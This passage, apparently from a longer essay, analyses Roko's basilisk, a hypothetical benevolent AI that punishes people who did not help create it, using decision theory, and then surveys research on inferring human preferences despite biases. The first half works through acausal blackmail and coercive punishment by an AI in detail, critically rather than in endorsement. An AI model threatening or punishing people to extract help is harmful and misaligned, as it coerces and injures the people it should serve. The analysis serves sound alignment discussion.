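RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, gives a detailed history of the argument in its article *Roko's basilisk*. On 23 July 2010, Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on LessWrong. He wrote it for people who donated money to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival. Some of them hoped that a very powerful AI would one day act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what people would jointly want if they knew more and thought better.

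Roko suggested that a benevolent AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but had not given all their disposable income to reduce them. Donors who foresaw this would give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. He called this punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

Oddly, the threat would not apply to people who had ignored existential risk. Roko imagined that they would live happily after the AI arrived, while perhaps the least generous half of those who had tried to reduce the risk would suffer. He also thought the AI would be more likely to punish people who had considered the possibility of punishment. Maria would therefore be safe if she had never heard of existential risk, but not if she gave half her spare income to reducing it.

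Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that would punish people for not donating to its development. In the comments, he proposed replacing CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". Many accounts instead present his argument as an appeal for donations. RationalWiki's article, for example, begins by comparing it to Pascal's wager and taking it to suggest that people should fund the AI's development. But the claim that a certain AI would punish people who did not donate is different from advice to donate, and someone who believes the claim has at least as good a reason to stop others from building the AI.

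The confusion is partly understandable, because Roko also suggested how existing donors might escape punishment. They could firmly commit to giving any lottery winnings to the cause, then buy a ticket. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of the draw happens in some branch of the universe, so some version of each donor would win and donate the money.

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted the post within four hours and banned discussion of it until October 2015. Many outsiders took the ban as evidence that he and his readers believed the argument. He later explained that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right, but had worried that someone might find a variant that worked, and thought no one would benefit from reading about it. He also called the deletion a huge mistake. Other users had generally rejected the argument, and the ban removed their objections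 along with the post, so people who were anxious about the idea had fewer answers to it.

A 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former readers asked whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the argument. Of the 1,606 who answered, 79.4% had not, 11.8% had but said they worried about everything, and 8.8% simply said yes. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these figures are only a rough guide.

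### What the argument assumes

Roko's conclusion that the AI would punish people depends on five claims:

1. A benevolent AI can do more good if people help to create it sooner.
2. It follows whichever policy has the best results, including results that come about because people predicted the policy before the AI existed.
3. Some people can predict the AI well enough that what they expect depends on what it would really do.
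4. These people would respond by helping.
5. The good that their help does outweighs the harm of punishing those who knew and still held back.

The first claim is plausible. More than 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could prevent most deaths would save many lives by arriving a day sooner. But haste could make the AI more dangerous, and Roko's donors were paying to reduce danger. It is also hard to say how much difference any one donor makes. The novelist Charles Stross pointed out that if a powerful AI develops by repeatedly improving a much simpler one, people living now contribute only very indirectly to its creation. He compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee her descendant.

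The balance of good and harm resembles Bentham's test of whether a punishment is profitable, with one important difference. Let f be the share of people who help if the AI's real policy is to punish, and f₀ the share who help if its real policy is to spare everyone. As before, b is the good each helper does, c is what helping costs her, and h is the harm done to each person the AI punishes. A policy of punishing does more good than harm only if

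(f − f₀)(b − c) > (1 − f)h.

A person who helps because she fears a punishment that the AI would never impose counts in both f and f₀. The AI benefits from her help whatever its policy is, so her fear gives it no reason to punish anyone.

In the earlier example, b is 100, c is 10 and h is 30. Suppose that 30% of those who know about the AI help it. If their expectations have no connection with its real policy, f and f₀ are both 0.3. Punishing the other 70% then does an average of 21 units of harm per person who knows about the AI, and gains nothing. For the policy to break even with f at 0.3, f − f₀ would have to be about 0.23, so more than three quarters of the helpers would have to be people who would not have helped a merciful AI.

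When the stakes are higher, less influence is enough to justify punishment. If each helper did a million units of good, a difference of about two helpers per 100,000 people would be enough. A utilitarian AI that counts billions of beneficiaries might therefore need very little influence over people in its past, but it would still have to make them more likely to help.

### Making a threat and carrying it out

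Once the AI exists, Maria has either helped to create it or not. Punishing her would use resources and hurt her without changing what she did. The AI would already have received any benefit from the prospect of punishment.

A state also punishes crimes it can no longer prevent, to influence what the people watching do next. The AI could likewise punish Maria to frighten people into obeying its later demands, but that would be ordinary deterrence. Roko's argument requires the punishment to be worthwhile because of its effect on decisions people made before the AI existed.

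Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among decision theorists, an agent should choose the action that causes the best results. Because the future cannot cause the past, an AI that followed this theory would not punish Maria for failing to help create it. If she knew how it reasoned, she could ignore the threat.

Roko had other theories in mind, which philosophers and computer scientists developed partly in response to Newcomb's problem. In this thought experiment, a being called Omega, which is very good at predicting people's choices, offers someone a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box. She can take both boxes or only the closed one. Omega has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box. Otherwise, the closed box is empty.

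A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, since nothing she does now can change their contents. But suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability a, whichever choice people make. Those who take only the closed box receive $1,000,000a on average, while those who take both receive $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − a). The first group receives more on average whenever a is above 0.5005.

Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory for problems like this one. An agent that follows it treats its choice as determining the result of its reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs, including inside an accurate prediction. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent follows the policy that is best overall for responding to whatever it might observe. People on LessWrong call these and similar theories logical decision theories, because agents using them consider logical connections between agents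 as well as causes and effects.

These theories also allow cooperation in some cases where causal decision theory rules it out. Suppose two identical copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate. They receive $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it receives nothing and the other receives $15. A causal reasoner refuses to cooperate, because refusing pays more whatever the other copy does. A logical decision theorist cooperates, because both copies will make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each and $1 each.

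The same kind of connection could make a threat effective. For example, Alice might know the exact program of Bob, an AI that people will build after her death. If the program would do something she hates unless she leaves Bob money, she may leave it to him. When Bob later decides whether to carry out the threat, he may treat his decision as connected to hers, since she made hers by working out what his program would do. He might then follow a policy of punishing people who refuse, even though each punishment is a loss by the time he imposes it.

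So if the AI follows a logical decision theory, the fact that the past is fixed does not by itself defeat Roko's argument. But the argument differs from Newcomb's problem in an important way, because it requires a person to predict a very powerful mind, whereas in Newcomb's problem a very powerful mind, Omega, predicts a person.

### Predicting an AI that nobody has designed

Yudkowsky objected in 2014 that, as far as he knew, nobody on Earth knew enough to become a target for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. An AI would do best if people believed it would punish them but it then didn't, since punishing them would use resources. To rule this out, a person would need very detailed knowledge of how the AI makes decisions, and they would have no good reason to acquire that knowledge because it could only expose them to the threat.

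Alice can read Bob's program, but Maria has only a rough idea of a machine that nobody has designed. She would probably form the same expectation whether or not the real AI was going to punish people. In that case f equals f₀, and the AI gains nothing by punishing. The argument therefore fails for people as they are, even if the AI follows a logical decision theory.

Horosphere, a LessWrong user, disputed this in the post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*. The post dates from 2023 or later, since it discusses "acausal normalcy", an idea Andrew Critch introduced on the forum that year. Horosphere argues that a person needs to understand only the part of an AI's reasoning that determines whether it punishes people, and that this part is simple enough for a human to follow.

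The simple reasoning in Roko's argument does not settle whether an AI would punish anyone. That also depends on the AI's decision theory, how much weight it gives to the harm, how many people it thinks it influenced, and whether its designers forbade it to punish. People can sometimes predict a mind they do not understand, as when a beginner predicts that a strong chess program will beat her without knowing its moves, but any of these factors could make a prediction of punishment wrong. Horosphere considers the possibility that an AI would go through the reasoning and then discard it, and accepts that a person who had expected punishment would then have been mistaken. Maria cannot find out whether she is making that mistake.

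She also cannot tell which possible AI to worry about. Yudkowsky noted in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite policy. The same objection applies to Pascal's wager, in which a person decides to believe in God because the possible reward is so large, since some other god might punish people who believe for that reason. *Roko's basilisk* reports that Roko himself made this comparison in 2020 and said his argument had the same weakness.

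### How people would respond

Even if Maria predicted the AI correctly, she might not help. People respond weakly to distant, unlikely penalties, even severe ones. Some months after his post, Roko put the chance of harm from these ideas at something like 1 in 500. In the earlier illustration, a penalty ten years away with an even chance of happening had to be about 27 units to move an unbiased group and about 1,500 to move a biased one. With a chance of 1 in 500, those figures rise to about 6,800 and 94 million.

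The AI might also be built after Maria dies, in which case it could punish only a simulated copy of her. The threat would then influence her only if she cared what happened to the copy. Some people on LessWrong believe that a sufficiently accurate copy of a person is that person, but many others would regard it as someone else.

Roko's AI would also require people to give all their disposable income to be safe from punishment. A former roommate of Roko's, whose research had partly inspired the post, thought that people who try to sacrifice everything for a cause usually end up exhausted or disillusioned and do less good than they would have by leading a balanced life. Extreme sacrifice also tends to put off onlookers. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a standard of 5% of income raised more money than one of 50%.

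Threats can turn people against whoever makes them. A commenter on Roko's post, Gerard, objected that threats of torture would bring the Singularity Institute, which researched safe AI, a mob with pitchforks rather than more money. Roko agreed and said he was on the mob's side. People who foresee that an AI will punish them can also see that they would be better off if nobody built it.

Others might try not to learn about the subject, since Roko's AI would spare people who did not know. Roko later wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas that led to his post. Horosphere said the threat would keep them from contributing to AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) even if they were able to. Horosphere was thinking of an AI that wants to exist for its own purposes, not a benevolent one. But avoiding the subject and refusing to help would both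 be bad for a benevolent AI, which needs well-informed people to work on making AI safe.

Two people's reactions are weak evidence of how most people would behave, but they show that f could be lower than f₀, because the prospect of punishment might drive away more helpers than it attracts. In that case, higher stakes would count against punishing people, because the AI would lose more good with each helper it drove away.

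### The policy of refusing blackmail

In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky proposed that people should accept acausal bargains that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. An AI that can tell how Maria would respond has a reason to threaten her only if she would give in. If she would refuse, it would have to either punish her at a loss or abandon the threat. She is therefore better off being someone who refuses, even though giving in may seem safer once she believes that a threat exists.

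A person can make threats unprofitable even if she sometimes gives in. With the figures from Bentham's test, a threat breaks even only if people give in at least a quarter of the time. This threshold falls as the AI's expected benefit from her help rises, so she would need to refuse more reliably if that benefit were very large.

Yudkowsky has applied similar reasoning to unfair demands. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide $10, or both get nothing. One demands $6, and the other thinks $5 each is fair. If the second person accepts the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6, the first gets slightly less than $5 on average. The first person therefore gains nothing by asking for more than a fair share, and the two still reach an agreement most of the time.

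A policy of refusal protects Maria only if the AI takes it into account. In a 2015 discussion on LessWrong, a critic pointed out that when both sides can commit, the one who commits first usually wins. Maria was born first, but the AI could adopt a policy of disregarding any commitment she makes. She could respond with a policy of disregarding that policy, and so on. Nobody has yet worked out a full theory of which commitments rational agents should respect, or proved that a logical decision theorist never gives in to blackmail.

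A benevolent AI has less to gain from such a contest than a selfish one. If a selfish AI commits itself to punishing people who will not give in, it loses only the resources it uses to punish them. A benevolent AI also harms some of the people it wants to help. If it can foresee that many people will refuse, this harm gives it another reason not to make the commitment.

The designers could also build an AI that does not blackmail people. The same critic objected that such an AI would no longer be purely utilitarian, and that Roko's purpose had been to show why people might want to reject a purely utilitarian AI. This is a fair reading of Roko. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had expected some design to torture people who did not help create it, he "would just build a different AI instead". Roko and Yudkowsky therefore agreed about what to do with an AI that would punish non-helpers, but disagreed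 about whether an AI that followed CEV would be one.

### Whether human weakness creates a reason to punish

Human irrationality may also support Roko's argument. People cannot reliably stick to a policy of refusing to give in to threats, and someone who knows she should ignore a threat may still be too frightened to. If enough people would give in, an AI might have a reason to threaten them that it would not have if they were perfectly rational.

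Rob Bensinger, who defended LessWrong's users in the 2015 discussion but criticised the ban, accepted part of this. He wrote that people do not follow any decision theory consistently, and that some would presumably give in to acausal blackmail, as some give in to the ordinary kind. He thought the argument would be interesting only if Roko had shown either that good reasoning requires people to give in or that some known irrationality makes it inevitable, and Roko had shown neither. But Bensinger's second condition is too strict, because the threat is worthwhile for the AI if enough people give in, even if others do not.

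Horosphere argued that many people remain deeply disturbed by the idea, even though they have read the objections and tend to discount the distant future. The 2016 survey only weakly supports this. Fewer than one in ten respondents reported anxiety about the idea without adding that they worried about everything, and feeling anxious is very different from giving away one's income.

With an ordinary threat, human weakness can create an incentive. If an AI already exists and tells Maria that it will punish her unless she pays, she can understand the message without understanding the AI. Her fear may be enough to make her pay. If the AI then punishes people who refuse, others will learn that it carries out its threats.

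An acausal threat is different because the AI cannot send Maria a message, so she responds to an AI she imagines. If she is frightened enough to help an imagined AI, she will help whether or not the real one would punish anyone, so her weakness raises f and f₀ equally. A later AI might benefit from her fear, but it could do so without harming anybody. People living now could also exploit her fear, such as by asking her for money.

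There might still be a slight connection between what people expect and what the AI would do. Careful reasoners might be slightly more likely to conclude that punishing people is the best policy if it really is. Horosphere's point about simple reasoning is most persuasive here, and it is difficult to prove that the connection is exactly zero. But the people best able to predict the AI are also the most likely to see the advantages of refusing to give in or of preventing anyone from building it. Roko's argument therefore depends on people who can predict the AI but miss these advantages and give in. There may be some, but the good they do would have to outweigh what the AI would lose through the people it harmed or turned away.

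The replies to Horosphere's post mostly questioned whether the subject deserved so much attention. One user wanted to separate the question of whether anyone is acting under such a threat from the question of whether a non-human agent could rationally respond to one. Horosphere answered that some people are trying to appease such an AI, and that the post could count as an attempt. Another user called the worry a bad use of time for anyone but professional decision theorists, because other risks from AI were more concrete and urgent. The same user asked whether it could ever be rational to punish a copy of someone from the past merely because the original had imagined having a copy.

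Horosphere's post discusses two earlier replies that challenged the argument more directly. A user named Interstice suggested that so many possible AIs would be competing to influence people that nobody could make an informed decision to obey any one of them. Horosphere thought that very capable AIs might find a way to cooperate instead. Tailcalled argued that an AI that began as a causal reasoner might redesign itself to keep acausal bargains, but only those that started after the change, so it would have no reason to honour a bargain with people in its past. Horosphere replied that this assumes a causal view of what is useful to an AI. But an AI that begins as a causal reasoner can use only that view to decide whether to change, so Tailcalled's objection holds unless people build the AI as a logical decision theorist from the start.

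Horosphere remained unconvinced and asked for a very powerful counterargument, if not a proof. According to the post, even a very small chance of sufficiently painful torture should outweigh everything else. By that standard, no argument about an uncertain future could be reassuring. The standard also cannot guide action, because it applies equally to an imagined AI that punishes people for helping and one that punishes them for not helping.

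## Telling what people want from what they do

An AI that wants to treat Maria well has to know why she has not given £50 to the health programme. Roko's imagined AI, by contrast, would punish donors who knew about existential risk and held back, whatever their reasons. If Maria does not care about the programme, the AI should probably leave her alone. If she cares but keeps putting off the form, it can fill in the form for her. If the number of lives does not move her enough to give, it can show her two programmes side by side.

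Maria's bank record looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the AI has to work out what she wants from what she does, which is called preference inference, and this requires a model of her errors. Even an AI that will never exploit a bias needs such a model. If it assumed that Maria makes no errors, it would have to treat every missed payment as a wish not to pay.

### Three explanations for one bank record

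Suppose the AI at first considers the three explanations equally likely. It then offers Maria a pledge that begins in six months, and she accepts. A person who does not care has little reason to promise anything. A person who postpones finds the offer easy to accept because the effort comes later. A person unmoved by numbers cares somewhat about the programme, but the six-month delay does little to increase that concern. The likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

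Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing what happened if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Explanation | Before | Chance that she accepts | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does not care | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 5% |
| She postpones | 1/3 | 0.7 | 0.233 | 74% |
| Numbers do not move her | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 21% |

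Another observation can reverse the ranking of the explanations. Suppose the AI shows her one programme that saves ten lives and another that saves a thousand for the same money, and she sets up a payment that evening. If the chances of her doing this under the three explanations are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.6, their probabilities become about 1%, 36% and 62%, so she probably had trouble grasping the number.

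The starting odds also matter. If the AI had begun by thinking that 80% of people like Maria do not care, and had split the rest evenly among the other explanations, her acceptance of the pledge would have left a 31% chance that she does not care and a 54% chance that she is postponing. But the results in the table depend mostly on the middle column, whose figures come from a theory of how people with each problem behave. An AI without the idea of present bias would have no row for postponement.

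### People as noisy maximisers

Computer scientists usually call this task inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set it out in 2000 with two purposes in mind, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts: to model how humans and animals learn, and to give a machine a goal that it could then pursue itself. The simplest methods assume that the person being watched acts optimally. Since nobody does, most researchers add random error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the commonest version, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c is

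P(c) ∝ exp(r · U(c)),

where U(c) is how much the person expects to value the result and r measures how reliably she picks the better option. At r = 0 she chooses at random, and as r grows she almost always chooses what she values most.

Random error does not describe Maria's behavior well. Suppose that paying is worth 1 unit more to her than not paying, and that r is 1. The formula gives her a 73% chance of paying in any month, so her chance of missing twelve months in a row is about 1 in 7 million. If not paying is worth 1 unit more to her, that chance is about 2%. An AI that began with equal odds would end the year believing, at odds of about 160,000 to 1, that she does not want to pay. Yet a naive procrastinator who does want to pay would also miss all twelve months. More data makes this mistake worse, because a bias repeats instead of averaging out as random errors do.

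### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an algorithm that infers preferences and errors together. It works in four steps:

1. Describe a possible person by what she values, what she believes about the world, how steeply she discounts the future, how noisy her choices are, and whether she discounts at all and, if so, is naive or sophisticated about it.
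2. Write a program that plans as that person would, including any mistake she makes about what her later self will do.
3. Run the program for every combination of these traits on a grid, and record how probable each makes the observed actions.
4. Multiply by the starting odds and rescale, as in Maria's table.

The test case is a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. No set of preferences would lead a perfectly rational person to do this, because someone who wanted doughnuts would have gone to the other branch, which was nearer to where Alice started. The algorithm infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive discounter. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past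 the doughnut shop. Beth, a sophisticated discounter with similar tastes, takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

If the algorithm does not assume that people know which places are open, it allows for other explanations. Beth might have taken the detour because she was heading to the noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

In another test, the person ate doughnuts on two occasions and took Beth's detour to the café on a third. A method that ignores temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' algorithm gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because the detour makes sense as a way to avoid temptation.

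Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with those of human judges. A group of 120 people who had first seen evidence that the walker liked the café rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the two routes. Smaller groups without that evidence wrote their own explanations, and agreed with the algorithm on the three most likely kinds. The comparison is weakest in the most important case, in which 50 people saw the three meals. Of these, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café, with a margin of 7 points either way, so the judges may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges is also a limited test of accuracy, as Evans and colleagues acknowledged when they called for other standards.

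The routes are informative because they show what a person planned as well as what they ended up doing. A record of where Alice ate would show only that she ate doughnuts, just as Maria's bank record shows only that she has not paid. Maria's acceptance of a pledge six months ahead is the closest equivalent to a route, because it is evidence of what she planned.

### Why behavior alone cannot settle it

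Evans and colleagues chose in advance which errors a person might make. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the more cautious approach of assuming nothing and inferring both the preferences and the errors from the data cannot work.

They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation, so p(R) = π. The AI sees only π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, since a planner can output π whatever R is. Maria's behavior is therefore compatible with her wanting to cure malaria, wanting to spread it, or wanting nothing. Watching her for longer does not help, because the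 theorem holds even if the AI knows exactly what she would do in every situation, including how she would answer the pledge.

The natural reply is that the silly explanations are needlessly complicated. Scientists prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data, and an AI could do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this fails. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

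- Maria wants nothing, and simply does what she does.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, including each missed payment, and is perfectly rational.
- She hates everything she does, and is perfectly irrational.

Any explanation that fits Maria can generate her whole policy by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines of code turn a program that does this into any of the three absurd explanations, so they are almost as short as the shortest possible explanation. Adding two minus signs to a sensible account of Maria also produces an account of nearly the same length in which she wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and plans so badly that she keeps failing to get it.

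Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could devise an odd language in which the sensible account is the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured, but did not prove, that sensible accounts are longer than absurd ones. They argued for this from the amount of detail a sensible account needs, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. But the twin with the minus signs is enough to show that we cannot use simplicity to tell a person's goals from their reverse.

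Inferring what people want from what they do requires assumptions about them that observation cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to Hume's point that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. People make such assumptions all the time. When a friend runs for a train and misses it, they assume she wanted to catch it.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, proposed assumptions that a machine could use to infer what people want from what they do. It might assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This is not enough, because a person who always pursues her goals is as consistent as one who has the opposite goals and always acts against them. The machine must also assume either that she is close to rational or that it already knows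 what she wants in some cases. For example, if Maria has booked a holiday, the AI can be fairly sure that she wants to renew her passport. If she also leaves that form until the last week, the AI has evidence that she puts off forms even when she wants the result. It could be wrong to apply this to a charity form, since her delay with the passport may be laziness while her response to the charity is a deliberate choice. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

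*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes a stated limit on how far from optimal each person's choices are. If the AI assumes that Maria's choices never leave her more than 2 units a month worse off, by her own standards, than her best option, then paying can be worth at most 2 units a month more to her than what she gives up. This limit narrows down what she might want without the AI having to identify her biases, but someone has to set it.

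Asking Maria what she wants doesn't remove the need for assumptions either, because her answer is one more piece of behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. The AI can reasonably assume that Maria usually means what she says, because otherwise it would lose its best evidence of what she wants. But it should remember that this is an assumption, especially when a different one would gain it £50.

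An AI that aims only to avoid manipulating people faces the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI manipulates someone, or overrides her preferences, when it pushes her into situations where she acts very badly by the standard of her own goals. To check whether it was doing this to Maria, an AI would have to know both her goals and where she goes wrong in pursuing them.

### What it costs to get the errors wrong

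An AI with the wrong theory of someone's errors can do more harm than one with a crude theory. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because it takes more work than expected. An AI that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might decide instead that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

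To avoid relying on any one theory, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn people's errors from examples. In the examples, simulated people moved around a grid to collect rewards, and were variously short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or naive or sophisticated about temptation. They then measured how much of the available reward an AI would collect by acting on the preferences it inferred. On average, the AI collected 67% when it assumed perfect rationality, 80% when it assumed noisy rationality, and 86% to 90% when it learned the errors. But because a neural network plans only approximately, using one in place of exact planning cut the result from 98% to 87% when the simulated person was perfectly rational, which cancelled out the benefit of learning the errors.

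Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much a perfect theory of a person's errors would help an AI infer what that person wants. They simulated people with one bias at a time and had the AI either use the correct theory or assume the errors were random noise. An AI that wrongly assumed noise could end up further from the truth than if it had learned nothing. An AI that knew the kind of bias, but not its strength, often did better than one that assumed noise. So an AI would gain from knowing that Maria is present-biased even if it could not tell whether her β was 0.8 or 0.9.

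More surprisingly, Chan and colleagues found that biased people can reveal more about their preferences than rational ones, provided that the AI understands the bias. In the earlier example of Maria's form, the bother of completing it was 10 units, being a donor was worth 100, and β was 0.8. Suppose each week of delay loses her L units. Without present bias, she completes the form at once whether L is 0.1 or 10, so the AI learns only that she wants to give. With present bias, completing it today is worth 70 and completing it next week is worth 72 − 0.8L, so she completes it today only if L is above 2.5. If she delays, the AI learns that she cares about the programme but values a week's giving at less than 2.5 units.

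The exception among the biases Chan and colleagues tested was the one that includes scope insensitivity. They modeled it, along with the tendency to mind losses more than gains, by having people feel a reward of size x as log(1 + x), so that a reward of 1,000 feels only about 2.9 times as large as a reward of 10. In the first set of simulations, this bias did not make people's wants easier to infer than those of rational people at any strength. This is probably because it turns large differences in value into small differences in motive, so people with quite different priorities act alike. If the result carries over to real donors, the AI may learn more about what Maria wants from her delays than from her weak response to numbers.

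It is uncertain whether this carries over to real people, since both studies used simulated people in simple worlds. The researchers had good reason to use simulations, because testing an inference about a real person requires knowing her true preferences, and they could learn those only by assuming something about how her words and actions reflect them.

### People who are still learning

Even a correct list of biases describes someone with fixed habits, but donors change as they learn more. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer about a person who starts out ignorant and improves. One version of their learner is "no-regret", meaning that her average loss per decision, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero.

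Watching such a person eventually reveals her best option. If the observer always guesses that her latest choice is best, the guesses will be about as good as her own choices. But no method is guaranteed to recover how strongly she prefers that option. Once Maria has settled on one charity, her behavior looks the same whether she thinks the others are nearly as good or worthless. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could recover the strength of preferences, on a fixed overall scale, for a different learner. She comes to know what she values but keeps making random errors in proportion to how close the options are, so an observer can tell from her errors which choices she finds difficult.

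The difference matters for any AI that wants to weigh harms against benefits. In Bentham's test, whether a threat does more good than harm depends on how much the person who gives in loses by helping. An AI that knows only which option Maria likes best cannot work out the size of that loss.

The result for no-regret learners also holds only if people improve over time. A naive procrastinator loses the same amount every week, so she is not a no-regret learner. An observer who treated her last action as her best one would conclude that she prefers not to pay, which is the mistake Evans and colleagues set out to correct.

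### Whether language models expect too much of people

An AI built on a language model may have no explicit theory of human error, but it picks up assumptions about people from the text it learns from. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested those assumptions on almost 10,000 problems in which people chose between two gambles. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rational benchmark, which was to take the gamble with the higher average payout. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark and only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions were noisy and matched neither well. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer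 to the human data.

They also gave models 47 cases in which someone had chosen among sets of objects, and asked what the person must like. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with people's answers. People seem to assume that others are more rational than they are, and the models' answers reflect the same assumption. This makes human judges a weaker check on an AI's inferences, since they may approve of an error they share. The judges of Alice's walk did recognise temptation, but they could watch her change course, and a bank record would give them much less evidence.

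Similar evidence comes from a game in which each player names a number between 0 and 100, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best answer is about 33. If everyone thinks of that, the best answer is 22, and players who could all reason without limit would choose 0. Real players stop after a step or two. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models expected too much logic from their human opponents and lost by playing "too smart". The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

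Those models are now at least a year old, and research on newer ones has concentrated on the choices they make themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov had 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Describing a purchase as a treat instead of a routine replacement made the models more likely to choose the premium version, as it does people. According to the theory they were testing, people do this because a treat makes them attend more to quality and less to price. In the ten models that allowed the comparison, only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both more attention to quality and less to price.

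Neither result settles what current models assume about people, but both are reasons for caution. A model that predicted Maria's choices by working out what it would do in her place might overestimate how rational she is. It might also predict her choices correctly in familiar situations for the wrong reasons, and then predict wrongly when the AI changed the price or the deadline.

An AI that overestimates people's rationality will tend to decide that Maria does not care. If it is gentle, it will leave her alone and she will lose the help she wanted. If it is willing to punish, the error is more dangerous, because it will mistake her for someone who thought about the programme and refused, and on Bentham's principles a penalty makes most sense for such a person.

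### Errors as a way of saving effort

A long list of biases is an unsatisfactory theory of human error, since the list may leave out the one that matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor a more unified approach called resource rationality. It treats people as making good use of limited time and computing power, which turns Simon's idea of bounded rationality into something that an AI can calculate with. Of the methods h that a person might use to decide, she uses the one with the highest value of

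E[U(h)] − C(h),

where E[U(h)] is how good its decisions are on average and C(h) is what it costs her to use it.

Suppose that an evening spent comparing charities would take Maria 6 units of effort and improve her choice by 4 units on average. She does better to give to a charity she has heard of. An AI that ignored the effort of thinking would infer from that gift alone that she prefers famous charities. An AI that accounted for the effort could do the comparison for her, leaving her with almost none, and see whether her choice changes. If she still picks the famous charity, she probably prefers it. The same reasoning may explain why people respond more to numbers shown side by side, which take less effort to judge.

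Resource rationality also rules out some of the absurd explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. A person who systematically frustrated her own goals would be spending effort to make herself worse off, which is not a sensible use of limited resources. But resource rationality can rule out these explanations only because it assumes that people are trying to get what they want. That is a normative assumption, though a more plausible one than most.

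Armstrong and Mindermann doubted that it would go far enough. Researchers might be able to show that many biases were good shortcuts in the environments where humans evolved, but doing so in practice seems extremely difficult, and it assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they do not. This objection is weaker if Maria learned her shortcuts during her own life, while pursuing her own goals. Even then, the AI can't observe the effort of thinking any more than it can observe preferences. If it may set C(h) as it likes, it can explain any failure to give by supposing that the form is exhausting. It has to estimate C(h) from other evidence, such as how long Maria takes to fill in other forms.

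### When there is no settled preference to find

All these methods assume that Maria has preferences that a single scale can represent, and that the difficulty is in observing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that people construct their preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose, and that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. Maria may care about her sister's security and about strangers' lives with no rate at which she would exchange one for the other.

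One alternative they mention is to represent what Maria values by ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose £50 for her sister is worth between 50 and 60 units to her, and £50 for the programme between 40 and 70. Neither option is definitely better by her own standards. If she keeps the money for her sister this month and gives it to the programme next month, a method that assigns each option a single number will treat the change as noise or bias. But she may have made no error, because her values did not settle the choice and she decided it differently each time.

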